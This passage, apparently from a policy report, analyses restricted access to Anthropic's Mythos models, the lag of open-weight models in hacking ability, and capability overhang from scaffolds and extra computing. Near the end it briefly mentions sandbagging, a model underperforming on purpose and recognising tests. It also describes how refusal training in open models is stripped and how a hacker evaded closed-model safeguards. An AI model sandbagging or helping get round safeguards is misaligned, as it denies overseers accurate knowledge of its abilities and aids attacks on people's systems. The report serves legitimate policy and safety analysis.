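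That protection lasts only while every company with such a model restricts it. In June Anthropic expected many other developers to catch up within six to 12 months and warned that some might release their models without safeguards. IAPS estimated that Chinese developers were about seven months behind American ones and could match Mythos Preview by November 2026 or sooner. If one of them published such a model's weights, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could keep its hacking ability from attackers.

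Anthropic had also shortened the period of restriction. On 2 June it wrote that it had not yet developed the safeguards needed for a general release. A week later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, although the model's filters blocked much of the security work that defenders outside Glasswing might have wanted it for.

### Did Anthropic overstate the danger?

Some critics suspected a marketing exercise from the start. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a commentator who thought the model "smells overhyped" and complained that outsiders could not evaluate it. Restricting a model makes the company's claims about it harder to check. The UK institute's tests partly addressed this complaint, but they used simulated attacks and could not show how many flaws the model would find in real software.

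Epoch AI's review in June concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in writing exploits. The evidence was weaker for an advance in finding vulnerabilities, a separate ability that people often confused with writing exploits. At 21 large organisations, the number of newly recorded serious vulnerabilities in May was 262% above its 2025 level, but Glasswing had also paid for an enormous amount of searching. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget.

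Two other results support that doubt. AISLE, a security start-up, said that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. Mythos Preview also reported five vulnerabilities in curl, but the developers confirmed just one, which was minor. Stenberg saw no evidence that the model found more, or more advanced, problems than earlier tools.

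Epoch AI nevertheless thought that the model might have a real practical advantage, because it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered. A model that can write an exploit can use it to test whether a suspected flaw is real, which saves human checkers time. But Claude's severity ratings were still too high. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared ratings for the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude had rated 91.5% of them as serious, and the maintainers 51.3%.

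VulnCheck's November count is another reason for doubt. The company attributed 442 officially catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published that year, and found that attackers had exploited only two. This is weak evidence about what would have happened after an open release, because most attackers did not have the model and maintainers may have fixed some of the flaws before anyone could use them. It still suggests that the number of flaws an AI model finds is a poor measure of the danger it poses.

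An attacker must both find a flaw and exploit it, and Mythos Preview greatly reduced the work of exploiting flaws. That supports restricting access even if the model is not better at everything. Willison, an independent software developer, acknowledged that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity, but thought the caution was justified. He had traced the OpenBSD fix in the project's public records and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old. Epoch AI also judged that if access were wide, defenders would probably have to patch much faster to prevent an increase in successful attacks. The restriction looks reasonable on the published evidence, although Anthropic's early counts of serious flaws made the model's advantage in finding them seem larger than anyone has shown.

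### Who should decide on access

People who accept the restriction may still object that Anthropic chose who would benefit. A commentary in UN Today points out that the company made this choice without a government mandate, international oversight or national accountability. The choice affected competitors, foreign governments and millions of people who depend on software whose makers were not on the list.

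IAPS noted that the first list of participants consisted mainly of information technology companies and appeared to leave out the main manufacturers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens and Schneider Electric. Anthropic had not named all the participants, so outsiders could not tell how much of the help reached open-source maintainers. The June expansion and the October programme for infrastructure reduced the imbalance between sectors, but Anthropic still decided which sectors came first.

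Anthropic's main defence is that it had little time. It argued in April that other developers would soon have similar models, and that some might not be committed to using them safely. No public body was ready to vet hundreds of organisations within weeks, and by the time one was, other developers would have caught up. Anthropic suggested that an independent body, bringing together companies and governments, might eventually run such projects, and did not claim that it should keep this role itself.

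Government control has its own dangers. The *UN Today* commentary mentions the fear that a state could monopolise the technology. Governments also use software flaws for spying. IAPS describes a Chinese system that passes newly discovered vulnerabilities to the state, which either reports them to developers or keeps them for attacks. A government that controlled access to the model could be similarly tempted to leave some flaws unfixed. An independent body with published criteria for access would reduce both this conflict of interest and the power of a single company, but to be effective it would need authority over all developers with comparable models.

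### What governments did and what only they can do

Governments took part early on, mostly through informal requests and emergency measures. The UK tested the model. The White House urged Anthropic not to give more organisations access, on national security grounds, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Axios cited. Anthropic went ahead and expanded access in June, after what it described as several weeks of close collaboration with its partners, the software industry and the US government.

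The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came ten days later. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called them an escalation in the use of export law to restrict foreigners' access to frontier models. The resulting shutdown also cut off access to Mythos 5 for defenders Anthropic had already vetted.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on clear rules and technical evidence. Only a government can create such a process and apply it to every developer in its territory, whereas a voluntary programme like Glasswing binds only the company that runs it.

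Governments can also require companies to disclose information they would rather keep private. IAPS recommends that the US government implement a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, and use the reports to learn whether AI is making attacks more common. It also recommends that the government test models' hacking abilities itself, because most evaluations still depend on what developers choose to publish. Such tests would have given the White House and the export-control authorities their own evidence when they tried to limit access to Anthropic's models.

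Much of the remaining work requires public money. Companies can donate to it, as Anthropic has, but few have a commercial reason to pay for security at a small hospital or water utility. IAPS asks the US government to support patching at these organisations and to keep funding the public databases that defenders use to identify known vulnerabilities. For open-source software, it suggests following a German programme that pays researchers who find flaws and maintainers who fix them.

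Finally, governments buy a lot of software and can set security standards for their suppliers. IAPS recommends finalising a US rule that would require federal contractors to follow secure development practices. Developers could use AI to look for flaws before they release a program, when one fix saves thousands of users from having to install a patch.

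## Open-weight models: when access cannot be withdrawn

Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start that would end if a developer published the weights of a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. How long defenders have therefore depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, whose weights stay on their developers' servers.

### How far open models lag behind

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of this lag for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro. For each one, the researchers looked for a closed model that performed about equally well and counted the months between the two releases.

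They used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each on a specific skill such as attacking a website or breaking a code. Eighteen of the tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, while the eight hardest require at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

The second kind was the cyber range, a simulated network that a model must attack step by step without human help. The main range, The Last Ones, is the 32-step simulation that Mythos Preview was the first to complete. It has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Each model made ten attempts.

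| Test | Open model | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| 32-step attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| 32-step attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

AISI concluded from these results that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. The newer estimate fits GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models. DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind on the long attack, since Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older than DeepSeek's model and had not been among the best closed models at hacking.

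Open models fell short mainly on long attacks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI has fewer ranges than short tasks, so it treats the range results as weaker evidence. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

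Epoch AI found similar figures using indexes that combine many tests. Open models had lagged by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry measured the hacking ability of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

The open models were also cheaper. A full-length attempt at the 32-step attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, which partly makes up for DeepSeek being weaker if only one attempt needs to succeed.

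### Which controls disappear and which remain

A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor use, ban users or enforce filters on downloaded copies. If it discovers a weakness, it can publish a better version, but users have to choose to install it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a company can publish a closed model's weights later but can never withdraw them once they are published. Z.ai, which publishes some of the strongest open models, helped to write the framework.

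A company that hosts the model keeps some control over its use. Z.ai can still monitor customers of its own service, and other firms that rent out access to GLM can monitor theirs. But people who want to avoid monitoring can run the model on their own hardware. In that case, the remaining safeguards are those the developer applied before publishing the weights.

One of these is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company removed security-related material from two stages of training but kept general coding tasks. The company then tested the model on writing working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in software such as Linux. A version trained on the full data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and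 the published version solved 81.0%. Removing the material doubled the failure rate, but the model could still do most of the tasks. Much of its hacking ability probably comes from general coding skill, which a developer cannot remove without making the model less useful.

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but AISI notes that people who have the weights can often reverse this training easily. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models. But it warned that users who host a model themselves can get around its safeguards however well it resists jailbreaks. Tse and colleagues also cite research in which further training on harmless data weakened refusals by accident.

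Some open models refuse very little to begin with. SaferAI, a non-profit, gave GLM-5.2 a set of offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. AISI says no current approach guarantees that an open model is safe, though combining several could reduce the risk.

Tests before release matter more for an open model because the developer cannot correct a mistake afterwards. The tests also need to cover what the model could do after someone modifies it. OpenAI ran such tests on gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models it released in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the company assessed how well the models resisted tampering. One test covered the practical knowledge and troubleshooting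 that biologists usually learn in the laboratory. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, one of OpenAI's leading closed models. The best models in the test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for a human expert.

DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, two open models that people could already download, did about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that releasing gpt-oss could make new biological capabilities available. Its tests informed the decision to publish the weights, which it could not later reverse.

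Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers of open models act on weaker signs of danger than developers of closed models, who can still add filters or restrict access.

A developer can delay publishing the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. The company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that the model's hacking ability grew faster than expected as Z.ai scaled up post-training. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners evaluated the model during the delay and that Z.ai then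 released the weights. Two weeks may be enough to find a serious problem with a model, but organisations usually need longer to fix the software it could attack.

### How much time the lag gives defenders

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If open models followed at the measured lag of four to seven months, one of similar ability would appear roughly between 7 August and 7 November, giving defenders 122 to 214 days. With the longer lag of 2025, they would have had until some time between October 2026 and February 2027.

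In that time, someone has to find a flaw, the software's developer has to write a patch, and users have to install it. Glasswing's early results suggested that a patch for a serious open-source flaw took two weeks on average, while convention gives developers up to 90 days. Installation takes longer than many people expect. Aspen Digital, a policy programme of the Aspen Institute, found that the median time to fully resolve a flaw that the US government lists as already under attack had risen from 32 days to 43.

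| | Patch ready after 14 days | Patch ready after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Time from report to typical installation | 57 days | 133 days |
| Last day to report the flaw if an open model arrives on 7 August | 11 June | already too late on 7 April |
| Last day to report the flaw if an open model arrives on 7 November | 11 September | 27 June |

Defenders had at least two months to search for flaws if patching was quick, but if it was slow, the shorter lag left them no time, even for a flaw reported on the day of the announcement.

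The calculation is optimistic in some ways. A median of 43 days means that half of the cases take longer, and organisations have more reason to hurry when a flaw is already under attack. Many flaws also had no patch, because open-source maintainers had fixed only a small share of those that Anthropic reported. A well-staffed company could repair its own products within the lag, but the volunteers who maintain open-source software needed much more time.

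Attackers often exploit a published flaw within a day, so an organisation that takes 43 days to install the patch is exposed for about six weeks. A capable open model would let more attackers exploit the flaw during that time.

### What open models could do by December 2026

Kimi K3, the first open model to complete the 32-step attack, arrived slightly before the calculated period. Moonshot launched it on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. CAISI (2026) tested it jointly with AISI and reported that it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. It was much less reliable than the best American models. On average, it reached step 17, while they reached step 28.5 and GLM-5.2 reached step 11.

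Kimi K3 was further behind at writing exploits. In a test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome, it never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome. The leading models did so for 20 flaws on average. One complete attack in a simulation therefore did not mean that Kimi K3 had caught up with Mythos Preview.

Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came much closer. Moonshot AI announced it in October in the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* and promised to release the weights by 4 November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matched the leading closed models of June 2026 on three new ranges that had stronger defences than The Last Ones. It was the first open-weight model to reach that level.

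*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) compares the two models' attacks on a simulated small company network with up-to-date antivirus software. When the attacker started inside the network, Kimi completed all 23 steps in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. In a harder version, where the attacker started outside without a password, Kimi succeeded once in ten attempts and Mythos 5 never did, though their average performance was similar. Each successful Kimi run cost about $42.

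Neither model could break into the third range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. By then, two of OpenAI's closed models could. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) found that both broke in on every completed run when AISI tested them without their usual safeguards.

AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held. An open model with roughly the abilities of Mythos 5 could be downloaded about five months after Mythos 5 and seven months after Mythos Preview. This was at the end of the period in the calculation. Kimi refused none of the tasks, so the testers had no safeguards to remove. If the same lag continues, anyone will be able to download models that can break into Zero Energy at some point in 2027.

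These results do not show that anyone with Kimi can break into a real company, because the simulated networks had no staff watching for intruders and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. Ten to 12 attempts on each range are also too few to show which of two similar models is better, and the tests did not cover exploit writing separately. But many real organisations have weak defences, and criminals can choose among many targets, so a model that succeeds once in several cheap attempts is useful to them.

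### The case for open models

Open weights have large benefits, some of which come from the same loss of control that makes a release risky. AISI mentions that an organisation can run an open model without sending its data to anyone, adapt it to a particular task and rely on it without worrying that the provider will change or withdraw it. Vetted security teams, for example, lost access to Mythos 5 overnight when Anthropic suspended it in June. In July, investigators at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, were analysing a break-in when the safeguards of closed models blocked their requests. They used GLM-5.2 on their own machines instead.

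Open weights also benefit researchers, because some safety research requires access to them and outsiders can check a developer's claims more thoroughly if they can examine the model itself. Tse and colleagues add that open models help people whose languages or professions large companies neglect, and that they spread control over AI beyond a few firms and countries.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, argued in April that the alarm over Mythos Preview repeated earlier mistakes. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he recalls similar fears about open models when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 and when it released GPT-4 in 2023, and notes that both scares passed. He also thought few attackers could afford to run a model like Mythos, which he roughly estimated would need about 100 specialised chips and cost around $10,000 a day. He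 wrote that such a model would help the best attackers but would not give everyone the means to cause a catastrophe.

The history only partly supports Lambert. OpenAI found little misuse of GPT-2, but Lambert himself says that open image generators have made it easy to produce fake sexual images of real people. He also calls the threat to computer security far more tangible than the earlier fears, and accepts that it might make some open releases hard to justify.

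Lambert's argument about cost has held up less well. Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly three trillion parameters, far fewer than the eight trillion he assumed for Mythos, and a successful attack in AISI's test cost $42 because the testers paid for each request instead of renting a cluster. The argument still applies to attackers who want to avoid all monitoring. Paying by the request leaves records with the model's host, so they have to run the model themselves, which is expensive for the largest models.

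Another defence of open models is that they may add little to what attackers already have. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker of modest skill who used two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models' safeguards flagged only ten requests. If closed models give that much help, an open model of equal ability adds less risk than it seems to.

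How much the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro added depends on the comparison, but it added a lot to what an ordinary criminal could do. Moonshot defended the release by saying that the model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Those closed models have filters and monitoring that a downloaded copy of Kimi lacks. AISI also compared Kimi with a version of Mythos 5 whose safeguards were off, which an ordinary criminal could not get.

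Small additions can also accumulate. GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 of the 32-step attack in June, Kimi K3 reached step 17 in July, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in November. A developer that compares its model only with the latest open one could call each of these advances modest, but together they changed what publicly downloadable models could do in five months.

The evidence supports treating hacking ability as a special case, with stricter tests and longer delays before release for the few open models near the frontier. It gives little support for a general ban on open models, since most are less capable and many people depend on them.

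### What policy can still do

Governments have the most influence before a developer publishes the weights. A US executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme in which companies share powerful models with the government for up to 30 days before release. Officials could use that time to test an open model and warn the makers of vulnerable software. But companies can decline to take part, and the scheme has no authority over developers in China, where the strongest open models come from. Zhang notes that British and American government bodies have called restricting open release one of the strongest safeguards, but that there is no clear procedure for deciding when to do it.

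After release, the options for controlling a model are weaker. In mid-July, the US administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models. A ban would affect law-abiding companies, including defenders, while criminals could keep the copies they had. A bill introduced in Congress that month would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down. Developers cannot shut down copies on other people's computers, so a strict version of this rule would amount to a ban on open release.

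Rules for hosting companies could limit some misuse, because many people will rent access to models too large for their own machines. A government could require these companies to monitor for attacks, as Anthropic does with its own customers. Attackers could still avoid this monitoring by running a model privately, but renting, the cheapest way to use the largest models, would become riskier for them.

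The remaining work is mostly to make computer systems harder to attack. Uren thinks governments should prepare for a time when everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their desk, and should put more effort into security than into restricting models. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has begun telling federal departments which flaws to fix first, based partly on whether attackers already exploit a flaw and whether the attack can be automated. In July the administration announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse meant to coordinate the handling of newly found flaws.

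Aspen Digital wants CISA to go further and give operators of power, water and other essential services a catalogue of useful models, both open and closed, with training and tested examples. It warns that operators given only a model would get long lists of possible flaws and have nobody who could tell which ones are real.

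## Abilities found after release: capability overhang

Users may get a model to do more than its developer's testers did, whether its weights are open or closed, because there are far more users and they have months to experiment.

### Three meanings of "overhang"

Writers on AI use "overhang" to mean three things. Latent ability is what a released model could already do if someone prompted it better, gave it better tools or let it work for longer. A hardware overhang is a stock of computing power that developers could suddenly exploit, for instance after someone invents a better training method. An adoption gap is the difference between what models can do and what people use them for. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, predicts that the adoption gap will last many years because people and institutions change slowly.

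Latent ability matters most when a company decides whether to release a model, because the company may have no safeguards ready for an ability it has not measured. The adoption gap offers little protection, since a criminal can use an ability that everyone else ignores. A hardware overhang mainly affects decisions about training the next model.

The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 1* uses the example of lying to explain why tests cannot prove a model safe. A single lie in a hundred tests shows that a model can lie, but if it never lies, the testers have learned only about those hundred situations. They also don't know how many other abilities they should be looking for.

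### More computing at the time of use

Goemans and colleagues, of Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that do not come from a better base model (the model as its developer trained it). They distinguish three sources of these gains: more computing at the time of use, better systems built around the model, and restricted assets such as classified data.

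A model can use extra computing to reason for longer before it answers, or to make many attempts and combine or choose among them. Early language models gained little from this, but reinforcement learning has since made models better at using long chains of reasoning. Goemans and colleagues cite a small Qwen model with four billion parameters that matched OpenAI's o3-mini on its high setting by using a technique for combining attempts. They also cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

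Hacking suits repeated attempts because an attacker can easily tell when one has worked. Suppose Kimi K3.1 Pro's one success in ten attempts against AISI's harder company network reflects a true success rate of 10%, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then 1 − 0.9^*n*, which is 65% for ten attempts and 90% for 22. If every attempt cost $42, as a successful one did, 22 attempts would cost about $920. A real company's staff might notice the early failures, so an actual attacker would probably do worse.

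Rare successes are also easy for testers to miss. If a model completes an attack in 3% of attempts, a tester who makes ten attempts has a 74% chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who pays for 100 attempts with the same model has a 95% chance of at least one.

### Better scaffolds

Goemans and colleagues' main example of a scaffold improving what a model can do is Big Sleep, a Google system that gave a language model tools such as a code browser and a debugger. Big Sleep was the first language-model agent to discover a previously unknown security flaw. Google built both the model and the scaffold, but outsiders have since built similar systems, and the spying group that used Claude Code in 2025 built its own.

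*ARC-AGI-3*, a set of puzzle games, gives a cleaner measurement because the same model has played the games with different software around it. The games come without instructions, so players must explore to work out the goal and rules. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. In the standard setup used by ARC Prize, which runs the test, the model keeps only the notes it writes. In an adapted setup, it also keeps its private reasoning from earlier moves, and the software summarises the history when it grows too long.

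*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%, respectively. The setup can also change which model scores higher. Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 80% with the standard setup, ahead of Astra, but ARC Prize's *Results* lists it at 97.72%, behind Astra's 100%.

The adapted setup's higher score did not come from using more computing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the costs for Astra's predecessor. GPT-6 Astra's best result was 62.7% on the standard setup, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% on the adapted one, at about $19,000. Even with its reasoning switched off, the model scored 96.7% on the adapted setup, where it no longer had to work out each game afresh after every move.

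Two months earlier, this kind of difference had made GPT-5.6 Sol, which officially scored 7.8%, look much weaker than it was. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official software discarded the model's reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. When OpenAI's researchers turned on two settings that the company already used in its own products, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had attributed earlier models' low scores to failures of understanding, in which a model noticed what one button did but misunderstood the game. Some of their weakness may have come from how they were tested.

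According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out such settings to compare companies' models fairly. That is reasonable for a ranking, but a safety test is meant to find out what users could get from the model, so it should use at least the settings ordinary customers have. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to look for the missing points. A developer testing for dangerous abilities has less reason to look hard, because a high score could oblige it to add safeguards or delay a release.

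Outsiders have found large gains too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on the open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, compressed to run on a single workstation graphics card. Its agents try short sequences of moves, record which rules they have confirmed or ruled out, and save useful code for later. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. That score is not directly comparable with ARC Prize's tests of commercial models, and one of Frieder's entries also used further training. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than a single trick, which makes such a gain hard for a developer to anticipate.

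Building a good scaffold may also take less expertise than it used to. Tufa Labs, which won the competition's first interim prize (ARC Prize, 2026), let a small open model play by writing and running code. When GPT-6 Astra had similar freedom, it wrote its own tools for each game, including a maze solver and a program that predicted the movements of patrolling guards.

*Frontier Lag* (2026) cites earlier METR work in which better elicitation changed results on certain agent tasks much more than a newer version of the model did. An organisation that repeats its old tests only when a new model comes out may therefore miss much of the change.

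### Restricted assets

The third source of gains is resources the developer does not have. A government might combine a model with classified weapons research, a secret list of software flaws or data on dangerous pathogens. Goemans and colleagues expect this to become more common as AI companies work more closely with national security agencies.

They offer little direct evidence of how large these gains are, since the assets are secret. They say specialised data can improve a model as much as a thousandfold increase in training computing would, citing *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). The closest figure in that paper is an estimate of 1,700 times, for a model trained further on scientific papers and tested on difficult mathematics. Davidson and colleagues thought some of their estimates of this kind were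 implausibly high, and a more cautious method gave "more than 67" for the same case. The scientific papers used for training were also not secret. Restricted data may well make a model more dangerous, but the thousandfold figure is poor evidence of how much.

Fewer people can exploit restricted assets than can write a scaffold. This limits the risk from criminals but not from governments, and a company may never learn what a government customer's version of its model can do.

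### Compute-equivalent gain

A scaffold might add ten percentage points on a coding test and five on a biology test, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell which improvement is bigger. Davidson and colleagues proposed measuring both in terms of training compute. The compute-equivalent gain of a technique is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without it.

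To calculate it, researchers measure how well a model trained with an amount of computing *C* performs with and without the technique. They then estimate *C*′, the amount of computing needed to train a model that performs as well without the technique as the first model does with it. The gain is *C*′/*C*.

In one example, a model with six billion parameters wrote 100 answers to each mathematics problem, and a specially trained checker chose the best. This beat a model with 175 billion parameters that answered without the checker. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much computing to train, so the method improved results more than a 26-fold increase in training computing did. Training the checker took about 0.05% as much computing as training the model, but answering each problem took about 200 times as much as before.

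| Technique | Kind of test | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of training | Computing for each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Many kinds | more than 9 | none | 10 times |
| Teaching it to use a calculator, search and other tools | Facts, arithmetic and dates | more than 20 | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Choosing among 100 answers with a checker | Mathematics problems | more than 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
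| An agent scaffold that searches and learns from errors | Coding | more than 10 | none | about 80 times |
| Further training on cleaned scientific papers | Difficult mathematics | more than 67 | 10% | unchanged |

These figures describe models from 2023 and earlier. Davidson and colleagues took them from papers by other researchers, who may have picked tests that made their techniques look good. The gain can also look large because more training barely helps on a particular test. Agent scaffolds are especially hard to measure this way, because a model without tools cannot browse the web or run code however much training it has had. The individual numbers are therefore rough, but together they suggest that people could often improve a model as much as training it with five or more times the computing power would, for less than 1% of the training cost.

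### How a model can cross a danger threshold after release

Suppose a developer has a test of hacking ability and treats a score of 50% as dangerous. Its new model scores 38%, so the company releases it with light safeguards. Suppose also that on this test each tenfold increase in training computing adds 12 points. All these numbers are invented. If *s* is the original score and *G* is the compute-equivalent gain of a later scaffold, the new score is

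*s* + 12 × log₁₀(*G*).

A scaffold with a gain of five adds about 8 points and brings the model to 46%, still below the threshold. One with a gain of 20 adds almost 16 points, which takes the model past the threshold to about 54% without any change to its weights.

Better testing would have reduced the surprise. If the developer had used the weaker scaffold in its own test, it would have measured 46% and known the model was close to the limit. The better scaffold would then have added only about 7 points.

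Davidson and colleagues also recommend a safety buffer, applying safeguards at a lower score than the score considered dangerous. To allow for a later gain of 20, this developer would have to act at about 34%, and the model would have needed stronger safeguards from the start. A company that sets the buffer too wide restricts models that never become dangerous. The right width depends on how much future techniques will add, which nobody knows at release. Davidson and colleagues suspected that techniques aimed at the same task have diminishing returns when combined, but they had too little data to show it.

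### Three ways that governing a model can fail

Goemans and colleagues use the term "model-level governance" for measures that depend on what a particular model can do, such as testing it before release and adding filters. They describe three ways these measures become less effective at reducing risk.

In an elicitation failure, the developer does not discover what users will be able to do with the model. The invented company above made this mistake when it tested without a good scaffold. Goemans and colleagues focus on this failure because they think developers will increasingly struggle to predict all the ways people might extend their models.

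A mitigation failure occurs when the developer knows about an ability but cannot prevent its misuse, for instance because attackers can get the same help from an open-weight model.

The third problem is that the expected harm from missing an ability grows as models become more capable. A company that underestimated GPT-2 risked more fake news than it had expected, but underestimating a current model's hacking ability by the same margin might expose a hospital or a power network to attack. Developers would therefore need to test more thoroughly just to keep the risk the same.

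Future models may make this harder. Most models today have fixed weights after release, but Goemans and colleagues discuss models that would keep learning from use. A test before release would then describe an earlier version of the model. Users might also weaken its safety training, deliberately or by accident.

### What deployment controls can do

A company that runs its own model can repeat its tests whenever a promising new technique appears. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch public leaderboards and sites where programmers share code for such techniques. If a new scaffold makes the model more dangerous, the company can tighten its filters or limit who may use the affected ability. This works only if the technique is public or the company spots it in use, and some harm may happen before then.

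Caps on computing reduce what users can gain from long reasoning and repeated attempts. With the 3% success rate used earlier, cutting an attacker from a hundred attempts to ten would lower the chance of success from 95% to 26%. An attacker with ten accounts would be back at 95%, so the cap's effect depends on whether the company can tell that the accounts belong to the same person. The cap also restricts legitimate users with large jobs, including defenders who search big programs for flaws.

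Monitoring can show a company what people are building with its model. Davidson and colleagues argue that developers who watch for dangerous enhancements and stop them may need a smaller safety buffer. Cloud companies, which rent out computers, could also look for signs of misuse among customers who run their own models. Goemans and colleagues think a warning about content combined with a sudden jump in computing use could justify a closer look. They doubt either signal would be enough alone, and caution that privacy law, contracts and cost could hinder such monitoring.

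Some of the responsibility could pass to firms that build products on other companies' models. If a coding assistant is much more capable than its base model, the firm that sells it is best placed to test it. Most such products add little to the base model's abilities, so Goemans and colleagues do not suggest the same duties for every chatbot or language-learning app.

### What needs better testing

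Deployment controls cannot show a company how much of a model's ability its tests missed. Some developers promise in their safety frameworks to elicit a model's full abilities, but the promise means little without a standard for how hard they must try.

Goemans and colleagues report that developers have begun to ask what an attacker with given resources could get from a model in a given time. A test might imitate a criminal group with $10,000, a month and no access to secret data. This is more practical than testing for everything the model could ever do, and outsiders can check whether the test matched the attacker described. Testing is still expensive, though. ARC Prize spent between $17,000 and $50,000 on each run of GPT-6 Astra, and those runs covered only puzzle games.

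Forecasts could help set the size of a safety buffer. They look most promising for gains from extra computing, since performance often rises with computing in a regular way that researchers can extrapolate. Gains from scaffolds are less predictable because they depend on new ideas, though experiments can measure how much past scaffolds added. Researchers do not even know how large the gains from restricted assets are today.

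Governments would have to help with tests that use their classified data. A company could work with a national security agency to test what its model can do with classified information about weapons or software flaws. The results might not apply to another government's data, and other companies could not easily check them.

Elicitation also normally assumes that the model is trying. If the model holds back, a larger computing budget or a better scaffold does not help much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, says that users of GPT-6.2 Astra have to worry about sandbagging, which means that a model does worse than it could. This is one writer's passing remark, but models have also become better at recognising tests.

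### Does the base model still set the limit?

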